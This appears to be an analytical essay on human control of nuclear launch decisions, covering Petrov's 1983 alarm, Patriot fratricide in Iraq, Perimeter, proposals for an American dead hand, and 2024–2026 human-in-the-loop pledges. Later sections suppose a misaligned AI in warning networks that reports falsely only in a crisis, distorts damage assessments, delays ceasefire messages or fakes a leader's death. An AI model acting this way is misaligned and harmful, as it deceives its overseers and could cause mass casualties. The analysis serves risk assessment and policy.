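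These details come mostly from interviews that Petrov gave years later, so they are less reliable than the memos American officials wrote within days. Many newspaper profiles credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed this in 2006, saying that neither country would have considered using nuclear weapons because of a single system's warning unless other sources, such as radar and intelligence, confirmed it. Russian officials had an obvious reason to describe their system as safe, but Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors would have had several more decisions to make.

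Petrov could influence how Soviet leaders understood the warning. If he had endorsed it, they would have received a false report with a human expert's approval, at a time when many of them feared an attack. He told the BBC that the rules required him to rely on the computer's reading rather than on the staff who saw nothing. He also thought his civilian education had made a difference, because his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to follow orders. If he was right, the outcome depended partly on who was on duty that night.

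### Patriot crews in the Iraq war

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, accepted false warnings and killed three allied airmen.

In March a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and would have threatened the battery. The plane did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because its equipment had failed.

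The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. The crew were trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than the ones they would face in Iraq, and it didn't teach them how to recognise a false alarm. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

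The battery was also operating "autonomously", by which the inquiry meant that it was working apart from the rest of its battalion, not that the computer fired without permission. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw less of the surrounding airspace than other units did. Officers in the NORAD cases could compare information from several command posts and sensors, whereas a human in the Patriot crew had full power to refuse to fire but very little information to justify refusing.

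About ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. It is possible that no one decided to fire them. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that the computers showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers brought to a ready state as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they were ready. The officer thought he was approving a reversible step, as Strategic Air Command's duty officer had when he told bomber crews to start their engines. But the bombers still needed another order to take off.

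A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The board also credited Patriot with probable or near-certain success against all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged. The crews' trust was therefore reasonable for the task they most needed Patriot to do, and hesitation could have killed the people they were defending. But they mistakenly extended that trust to cases where the computer was much less reliable.

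Patriot crews differed from nuclear commanders in several ways. They had seconds or a minute to act, a wrong shot would kill a few people rather than millions, and they were already at war and expected missiles. The last difference is the least reassuring, because a nuclear false alarm could also come during a war. NORAD's alarms came in peacetime, when officers had no particular reason to expect an attack.

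### Experiments on automation bias

Patriot crews worked under conditions too unusual to show how people treat machine advice in general. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied that broader question in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn measured whether people changed their answers to follow the advice, and varied how well tested and competent the adviser was said to be.

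People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People's use of the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI, and whether the adviser was described as competent or well tested.

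The participants were members of the public who faced no real danger, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a warning centre. *What is Human in Judgment?* found less bias among cadets at the US Military Academy, which gives some reason to expect officers to do better. But the cadets did not face incoming missiles either, and they had not spent years watching a system get almost everything right.

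The finding about partial knowledge may matter most for training. A short course on what an AI warning system does well could move officers from mild distrust to excessive trust. To avoid this, they would need to practise handling cases where the system fails, which was largely missing from the training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

### Whether officers would doubt a more convincing system

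People caught every known nuclear false alarm, often within minutes, as optimists can fairly point out. But this record would look good even if past officers had needed a lot of luck, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left few people to record it.

The number of serious cases is also small. Even if officers misjudged one in three warnings that reached a threat assessment conference, they would have judged four in a row correctly about one time in five. The reasons officers gave are better evidence for human control, because they show how officers reached the right answer and whether the same method would work again.

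Many of the false alarms were crude. In 1980 the reported number of missiles kept changing and differed between command posts, and in 1983 the computer reported an attack too small to make sense. The simulated attack of 1979 was much more convincing, but officers rejected it within six minutes because the satellites and radars did not show the attack that appeared on the screens. This gives some reason to hope that officers would reject a false report, however persuasive, from an AI system that could corrupt only one part of the warning network. It is little guide to what would happen if an AI system combined all the data before anyone saw them.

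An AI system might also explain away a disagreement between its warning and the radars. The computers of 1979 could display missiles but could not explain why the radars had detected none. A language model could attribute this to a cyberattack on the radars and cite intelligence reports that were individually true. An officer with three minutes left would have trouble checking that explanation, which the officers of 1979 and 1980 did not have to do.

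Those who favour AI in early warning reply that it would leave officers with fewer false alarms to catch. Hart and Goldwater explain that sensors must be sensitive enough to miss no launch, so they also react to many harmless sources of heat. Better software could recognise more of these without becoming less sensitive to real missiles. It might have identified the falling rocket body of October 1979 by comparing its track with a catalogue of objects in orbit, or learned before Petrov's shift what sunlight on high clouds looks like. With fewer false alarms, fewer bomber crews would start their engines, and a mistake would be less likely to coincide with a crisis.

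The benefit depends on where the errors arise. The simulated attack and the faulty chip caused false alarms without any sensor error, so software that was better at recognising missiles would not have prevented them. NORAD dealt with these faults by moving its tests to a separate computer and checking its messages, which required no AI.

An alarm from a more accurate system is also more likely to be real. Suppose an old system produces 50 false alarms a year and a new AI system produces one every ten years, and that both would detect any real attack. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, an alarm from the old system has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being real, compared with about 1 in 100 for the new system. Officers should still assume that an alarm from the new system is false, although they might find this difficult if they had never seen it make a mistake.

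Now suppose that, during a crisis, the chance of an attack in the coming week is 5%. The old system produces about one false alarm a week, so its warning would still be false about 95% of the time. A warning from the new system would be real about 96% of the time. It would be reasonable for an officer to believe that warning on the available evidence, so doing so would not be automation bias.

This is the situation where a misaligned system could do the most harm. Its past accuracy would be genuine, but would be weak evidence that its report in a crisis was true, because it might have a reason to make a false report only then. Telling officers to be more sceptical would not help much, since the same scepticism would lead them to reject a real warning 96% of the time. They would need evidence that the AI system had not processed. An air force could provide it by sending raw data from some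 satellites and radars directly to the command posts, as the United States did in 1979. It would also have to keep training people to read those data, even after years in which the AI system had read them better.

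## Perimeter and human control after the first nuclear strikes

The officers who doubted the warnings of 1979 and 1983 could wait to see whether any missiles landed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a backup command system that Western writers often call Dead Hand, in case missiles did land and killed everyone who could order a reply. Soviet designers and officers give conflicting accounts of Perimeter, but they mostly describe a system in which a person takes the last step. That is less extreme than some people suggest when they cite Perimeter as proof that a state has already let a machine decide on nuclear war.

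### How Perimeter works

Perimeter supplements the ordinary Soviet launch procedure, which Podvig (2025) reconstructs in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In peacetime the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably confer over a secure network. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals, the Soviet counterpart of the American nuclear football. This command opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to fire. The leaders could still decide not to fire, and might have treated a single explosion as an accident.

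The leaders could die after sending the preliminary command but before giving the launch order, so the preliminary command also authorises a reserve command post to order the launch. The post must first confirm that nuclear explosions have occurred and that the leadership and the General Staff's main command post are gone. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* lists similar conditions under which duty officers in a bunker could launch the command rockets: advance permission, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and the loss of all communications.

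Perimeter's command rocket carries a powerful radio transmitter. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, identifies the rocket as the 15A11, a modified intercontinental missile that broadcasts the launch order in flight to any missiles that survive in silos and on submarines. The order therefore doesn't depend on cables or intermediate headquarters that the first strikes might have destroyed. Ryabikhin dates the system to 1986, and others date it a year or two earlier.

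### Whether the last step was ever automatic

At least one Soviet designer wanted to do without the duty officers. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarises, from notes, a 1993 interview with Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than 30 years building and testing missiles. Surikov said his team designed a trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors that would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and the party official in charge of military industry approved it, but Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

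General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems but abandoned them because they seemed too dangerous and unreliable. However, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that several interviewees in the same project believed the automatic trigger had entered service, to be activated only in a crisis.

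Soviet documents may explain the confusion. According to Podvig, they show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on during a "threatening period", after telling the enemy about it. The idea didn't win enough support, and the command system never operated that way. People who had heard about the proposal could easily have remembered it years later as real. The documents and Surikov's account of his own design's rejection seem better evidence than the recollections of an automatic system, but Podvig adds that outsiders don't know how much freedom the operators of the reserve post have.

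The person in the bunker would have little information to guide the decision to launch. The main source for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) is Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel. Thompson asked him whether any officer would refuse to launch if he were isolated with a checklist and surrounded by evidence that the enemy had just destroyed his country. Yarynich replied that he could not say what he would do himself.

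That officer could refuse, but would have no superior to consult and little information beyond what the sensors showed. This is poor by the standard of effective human control, but it is still worth something, because people may hesitate even when their instructions are clear. Burr and Savranskaya describe a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise.

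Soviet designers were more willing to remove people from the warning system. According to Ryabikhin, an early plan for the warning satellites included a visual channel through which an operator would help assess the situation. The designers later dropped the channel, arguing that top professionals had written and checked the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and his performance depended on his emotional state. Petrov's false alarm is a good reason to doubt this argument, since he correctly judged that the algorithm was wrong.

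Much less is known about Perimeter today. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that it existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, who was the force's chief of staff in the 1990s, later said it was functioning and had been improved. Ryabikhin treats its present capabilities as unknown, including whether its central component runs on AI software. No official source has confirmed that it does, so descriptions of Perimeter as an AI system that controls Russia's arsenal are based on rumour.

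### Why Moscow wanted it and Washington did not

A government that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war can either launch sooner or make sure that someone will still be able to launch later. Launching sooner was especially risky for the Soviet Union. Podvig explains that it had no radars outside its territory to detect missiles early, and that satellites would not have given its leaders much more time to decide. Fear of a surprise attack was also strong in those years. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* links Perimeter to a Soviet belief that Reagan was willing to start a nuclear war.

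Perimeter could therefore make a false alarm less dangerous, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will happen even if he dies has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's sources, said this was its whole purpose. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads". The secrecy around the system fits his explanation, because Perimeter could not deter an enemy that had never heard of it. But the Soviet Union kept most military matters secret, so this is only weak support.

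It also matters whether Soviet leaders believed the system would work. Surikov said that the people who understood Soviet missiles and communications well did not expect them to survive an attack, and so preferred to strike first. Podvig disagrees and thinks the military was fairly confident that enough weapons would survive. He cites a document which assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If Surikov was right, Perimeter would have reassured only leaders who did not understand it well.

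The United States had less need for a system like Perimeter. Some of its missile submarines are always at sea, where a strike on Washington would not reach them, and airborne command posts can take over from headquarters on the ground. Soviet geography made submarines harder to deploy, which is one reason Moscow relied so heavily on missiles in silos. ChinaTalk's introduction to its discussion of nuclear weapons and AI likewise says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

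### The 2019 proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin challenged this judgement in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), arguing that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders. They cited an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and pointed to stealthy cruise missiles that radar might never detect.

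They considered four options. The first was for the United States to build forces able to absorb a first strike, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. The second was to attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to. The third was to place its own fast weapons near Russia and China, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control. They saw serious drawbacks in each of these. The first, for example, meant accepting many American deaths. The fourth option was an AI system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces.

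Lowther and McGiffin say the United States "may need" this, and that their main concern is that existing plans ignore the shrinking time for decisions. They also admit that AI often fails, and they point out that nobody can train a system on repeated nuclear wars the way a program can learn the board game Go by playing it over and over.

The proposed American system would be much more dangerous than Perimeter in one respect, despite the shared nickname. Perimeter's reserve post may act only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. The American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, while the president was still alive. If it had been running in November 1979 and had treated NORAD's display as accurate, it could have answered a simulated attack with real missiles. The third and fourth links in the chain would both depend on one machine, because no person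 would have to believe the warning before the launch.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, rejected both the premise and the remedy. He argued that a hypersonic glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long route, which gives leaders more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but one the United States has lived with for decades. If leaders need more time, they could gain it with mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, or sealed instructions for submarine captains.

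O'Brien did not object to AI in intelligence work, where he thought it might have helped in 1962. That year, American analysts had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Software that connected them in time could have warned American commanders what they were risking when they planned to bomb and invade the island during the crisis. But he objected to using AI for launch decisions, because an enemy would feed false data into the system before a war and destroy its sensors once the war began. Unlike a Go program, which always has the position of every piece, the system would have to work with false or missing data. Ignoring the gaps would not make it safer, and stopping whenever data went missing would make it fail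 in the situation it was built for.

O'Brien's argument about warning time is convincing for most of the weapons that Lowther and McGiffin list. Even where Lowther and McGiffin are right that only a few minutes would remain, more survivable forces seem a better answer, because they would let a president wait without giving up the ability to retaliate.

The political scientist Nathan Orlando has since revisited the question in the journal *Survival*. According to a summary by the Russian outlet RTVI, he sees certainty as the main attraction of a dead hand, because the strikes would go ahead even if part of the command network failed. He grants that attackers might be more cautious if they suspected that no human conscience could prevent retaliation, but concludes that putting AI in charge would not improve security, partly because such systems handle unfamiliar situations badly.

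### Whether people could keep a nuclear war limited

These proposals all concern whether a state could retaliate. People would also have to be able to stop fighting, and strategists argued about whether they could throughout the last years of the Cold War.

During the late 1970s and the 1980s, the Pentagon adopted plans for limited nuclear strikes, hoping to control escalation and make all-out war less likely. Planners reasoned that if a president could answer a small nuclear attack only by destroying Soviet cities, he would have to either do nothing or invite the destruction of American cities, and the Soviets might guess that he would do nothing. He might actually order a strike on a few military targets, and the Soviets would then have a reason to stop because they would still have cities to lose.

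James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, made a different argument for these plans. He said the Soviets did not believe a nuclear war could stay limited, so threatening a limited strike would frighten them as much as threatening a large one. This is a reasonable argument for having such plans, but it does not help a president who has to carry them out, because it assumes the other side expects any nuclear war to escalate.

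Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, made the best-known case against limited nuclear war in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981). *The man who sank the myth of controlled nuclear warfare* (Kampmark, 2016) describes Ball's opponents as trusting that human sense would somehow prevail. Ball's objection was largely practical, because to keep a war limited, each government must know what the enemy has hit, restrain its own forces and communicate with the other side about ending the fighting. These tasks depend on command posts, satellite ground stations and communications links, which are fewer and more fragile than the weapons they control. Nuclear explosions also produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics far from the blast. Ball therefore expected control to become very difficult after several tens of strategic weapons had exploded, even if neither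 side had aimed at the other's command system.

A government might also deliberately strike to cut off the enemy's leaders, since that could weaken the retaliation. But the same strike would remove the people who could agree to a ceasefire.

The Soviet interviews give Ball some support. Officials had considered responding proportionately to a limited American attack, but they doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited for long. Ball thought any prediction about such a war was speculative, and Cimbala (2012), in *On Nuclear War*, notes that the debate was still unresolved when the Cold War ended. Communications have changed greatly since 1981, which could strengthen or weaken Ball's argument. His argument is much stronger for an exchange of fifty weapons than for one of two or three, because most of the network would still work after the smaller exchange.

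### What predelegation adds

Leaders can prepare for a loss of communications through predelegation, which means giving subordinates launch authority in case an attack cuts the leaders off. President Eisenhower gave such authority to some senior American commanders in the 1950s. Podvig writes that Soviet planners in the 1960s assumed they would have time to delegate launch authority during a crisis if they needed to. Perimeter's preliminary command is a narrow form of predelegation because it authorizes one reserve post to launch under set conditions. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal would have delegated launch authority to a machine.

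Letting commanders launch nuclear weapons without asking makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders. It also makes a war harder to stop, because a president who agrees to a ceasefire has to reach everyone who might fire on their own. Suppose 20 commanders have this authority and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to use it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one fires is about 64%. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, asked how far down the authority should go, and whether it might end up with a 35-year-old officer in West Germany or Turkey.

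### Where a misaligned system could do most harm

Ball wrote about damaged equipment and frightened people, not AI. Extending his argument to a misaligned system is an inference, but much of it still applies.

In 1979 officers rejected a convincing false warning of an attack by comparing it with data from satellites and radars, which showed nothing. After the first strikes, officers might have nothing to compare a warning with. Suppose they start with four independent sources of information, each with a 30% chance of surviving. At least one will survive about 76% of the time, but two or more will survive only about 35% of the time. In about two cases in five, officers would have exactly one source and no way to check it. If that source were a misaligned AI system, the best information available could be false.

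A misaligned AI could do especially serious harm by distorting damage assessments. A limited war depends on each side recognising that the other has held back. A system that reported a strike on an airfield as a strike on the neighbouring city could lead a president to order a much larger reply than he intended. A system that ranked the president's options could have a similar effect by rating a pause as hopeless. One that relayed messages could delay an offer to stop or an order to hold fire, and the commanders waiting for it would probably attribute the delay to the war.

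Predelegation would also make false reports about the leaders dangerous. If a misaligned system convinced commanders that a living president was dead, authority could pass to people who knew less and had orders to retaliate. Perimeter's conditions would be easier to meet by mistake in a limited nuclear war than in peacetime, when software would have to fake nuclear explosions as well as silence from Moscow. During the war, the explosions would be real, and the leaders might already have sent the preliminary command. A failure of communications would then be the only condition left, and malicious software could cause one. The duty officers could still refuse to launch if they suspected that Moscow had survived.

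A well-designed system could instead find a working route for a ceasefire message or show that an attack had been smaller than it looked. In either case, leaders would have to trust the system when they were least able to check it.

Schneider thought that by this point it hardly matters whether AI makes the decisions, because a war in which they have fallen to stressed presidents or isolated colonels is already a disaster. But several thousand nuclear explosions would be far worse than one. If one country uses a single weapon and a misaligned system then tricks the other into responding with its own, the nuclear exchange is AI-caused, even though people fired first. If both sides have already used nuclear weapons, the exchange is not AI-caused, but AI might still cause most of the deaths.

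## The 2024 US–China statement and the other rules that keep launch decisions human

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying words, that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. Xiaodon Liang's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (Arms Control Association, last reviewed July 2026) collects their statements. Most of the promises concern the fourth link of the chain, in which someone orders a launch or has already delegated the authority to do so. Few cover the warnings and advice that person would rely on. Only the American promise has a basis in law, and none is part of a treaty.

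### What Biden and Xi agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that military AI called for caution. The official Chinese summary also affirmed the need for human control, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that this was the two countries' first such statement.

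The agreement on nuclear weapons consists of that one sentence. It doesn't define human control or give either country a way to check on the other. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls the consensus nonbinding and leaves open whether later administrations will follow through on it. Shanahan is a lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

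People often describe the agreement as stronger than it was. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes Biden and Xi as agreeing that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch. This is a natural reading because the agreement's sentence on human control comes in a paragraph about AI, but that sentence would also allow an AI system to detect an attack, judge its size and recommend a response, as long as a president then approved the response.

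### American law and the joint promise with Britain and France

Congress addressed the subject the same year in its defence authorization act for fiscal 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* begins with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion with no legal force. In it, Congress welcomes AI as a way to strengthen early warning networks and strategic communications and to make planning more efficient, but urges care that AI does not make these systems easier to compromise.

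Under a statement of policy in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether by affecting how weapons work, how crews validate orders, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Because the policy is in an enacted law, a president cannot repeal it alone. But it bans no particular system, requires no report and sets no penalty. It also requires human action only in carrying out the president's decision, and does not cover how the president reaches that decision. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement from an advocacy group that helped develop the clause, presents this limit as intended, since the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

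The executive branch has promised more than Congress. In August 2022, in a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to missile warnings and intelligence estimates, since both inform a president. But as Shanahan points out, the paper does not mention AI. "Involvement" is also a low standard, which an analyst might meet by forwarding a machine's assessment without checking it.

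Biden's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 applied the same wording to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so it covers attempts to stop a nuclear war as well as the choice to start one.

The Trump administration kept most of this in its report to the 2026 NPT conference. It promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, and it probably is one, but the report omits the phrase "all actions critical to." The older wording seems to require a person at every critical step, while the newer wording might require only one person somewhere in the process.

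The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" describes a weapon that needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve each attack. This distinction works well for an armed drone but is harder to apply to a warning network, which does not attack anything. As of July 2026, Liang found no agreed definition of how states might use AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about putting the principle into practice.

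### What the other nuclear-armed states have promised

Britain had also made a promise of its own two months before the joint paper. The other statements in Liang's list come from Russia, China, India and Pakistan:

| State | Where it made the statement | What it promised or supported |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
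| Russia | Report to the 2026 NPT conference | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | People take "ultimate responsibility", and all relevant weapons systems are under human control |
| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Comments on a 2024 UN resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

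Israel and North Korea are not on the list. India repeated its position at the United Nations in October 2026. According to Republic World's *India Urges Legally Binding Nuclear Disarmament Framework at UN*, India's delegate also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions".

The table simplifies Russia's position. In December 2024, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI and described several ways of exercising it. But it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it. The objection has some merit, since governments that use the phrase have not agreed on a test for it. The objection also allows Russia to endorse the principle at home while resisting any text that others could hold it to.

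### How the nuclear powers voted at the United Nations

Mexico submitted a draft resolution on the principle to the General Assembly in 2025. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate reassured other countries that the draft had no budget and created no new process. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and to confirm that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. States may voluntarily report their safeguards to international forums, "without prejudice to national security".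 Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, it is not binding.

The United Nations vote on the resolution was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

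Their promises may still be sincere. The resolution covers the whole command system, whereas most of their statements cover only the launch decision, and it calls for them to publish policies on equipment they keep secret. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that autumn, having supported a similar one the year before. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it said the broader text might lead to centralised global control of a critical technology. American diplomats may have had the same worry about the nuclear resolution. Still, the votes show that these governments prefer promises they can interpret for themselves.

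The NPT review conference of spring 2026 was a chance to agree on common wording. Proposals for human control of NC3 had unusually broad support at first, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). The second revision of the draft outcome called for full and effective human control "at all times". The drafters removed this from the next revision and left only a general mention of discussions about emerging technologies, according to Elbahtimy's commentary *One Day To Go*. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts, even though its own national report to the conference called human involvement an "immutable constant".

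The cut made little practical difference because the conference produced no outcome document. It was the third review conference in a row to end without one, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that a dispute over Iran did the most to prevent agreement. At a meeting later that year, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control and warned about AI in command and early warning systems. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

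### What AI is known to do in and around nuclear command

The promises would matter less if armed forces kept AI out of warning and analysis. There is little public evidence on whether they do, and much of it comes from officials describing their plans.

The best-documented military AI systems are used in conventional warfare. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, American and Israeli forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran to track possible targets and assign them for attack, and American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Shanahan also mentions the image-recognition models of the Pentagon's Project Maven and the generative AI tools that US agencies were trying out in 2025. None of these is part of NC3, but in a crisis with another nuclear power, similar tools would influence what American officials believed about the enemy's forces.

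Strategic Command has become more definite about its own use of AI. In March 2025 its commander, Anthony Cotton, told senators that the command "will use" AI to enable and speed up decisions, and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. A year later his successor, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret large streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Correll's statement as a sign of how quickly AI is moving into nuclear operations. The statement suggests that staff at the headquarters already use AI, but leaves unclear whether the data include missile warnings or whether any output goes into the briefing a president would hear.

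Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was "all but certain". Correll's statement is compatible with both judgements, since analysts at a headquarters can use AI without connecting it to the warning network. By September 2026, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative was describing AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. Her examples of AI in targeting, intelligence and decision support came from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

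Less is known about other countries. China's armed forces are building a network that uses AI to combine data from land, sea, air and space units, according to the AI Frontiers commentary. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related proposals, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. This is some evidence that the Chinese military isn't seeking such AI, although it might not advertise a secret nuclear project.

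### Why leaders may never hand over the decision

The AI Frontiers commentary makes the optimists' case on the fourth link in more detail than the forecasters of 2022 did. Its author argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch decision to a machine, now or later, mainly because leaders trust their own judgement and would not want to. A president who would not let an AI system choose a Supreme Court nominee is very unlikely to let one start a nuclear war. Voters would also object, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time".

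Authoritarian leaders have even more reason to keep the decision to themselves. China's "Chairman Responsibility System" gives launch authority only to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. The author thinks Chinese leaders want AI so that they can direct military operations more closely from Beijing, which would be hard to combine with letting a machine make the most important decision, whether to launch nuclear weapons.

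The commentary also questions whether armed forces need such a machine. In a conventional war, commanders have to find moving targets, hit them, check the damage and try again, all faster than the enemy. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance, so finding them faster helps little. The commentary raises the same concern as O'Brien, that an enemy would feed false data to an automated launch system, and adds that developers have found it very hard to make AI resistant to this.

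These are good arguments against formal delegation, and the Soviet decision to keep officers in Perimeter's bunker fits them, but they have exceptions. Shanahan and Kimball both worry that AI will be used to track mobile missile launchers and submarines, whose locations change. A country hoping to destroy an enemy's mobile missiles before they were fired would want the same fast search as in a conventional war. Leaders also give up authority when they fear losing it anyway, as Eisenhower did, although he gave it to commanders he could choose and dismiss.

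The problem of manipulated data is a reason to keep AI out of warning and analysis as well. Armed forces know about this weakness but are adopting AI for analysis anyway.

### How a leader could lose control while still deciding

Shanahan accepts that automating launch authority is among the gravest dangers, but thinks it is well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. He is more concerned about AI that affects what leaders believe. An error in one system could spread to others that rely on its output, and automation bias could then keep officers from questioning the result. A language model could also contribute to an intelligence assessment outside the nuclear system, and people who later used that assessment in nuclear planning might not know that AI was involved.

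Suppose analysts ask a language model to summarise thousands of intercepted messages about a rival's missile exercise, and the summary overstates the signs that the exercise is cover for an attack. One analyst shortens the summary, and another agency cites the shortened version. The claim reaches the president as a single line in a briefing that doesn't mention AI, and the president orders a strike. A person has made the decision, and everyone involved has acted within their authority.

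Neither the Biden–Xi sentence nor Section 1638 would prevent this. The 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France might prevent it, but only if human "involvement" meant checking what the model had written.

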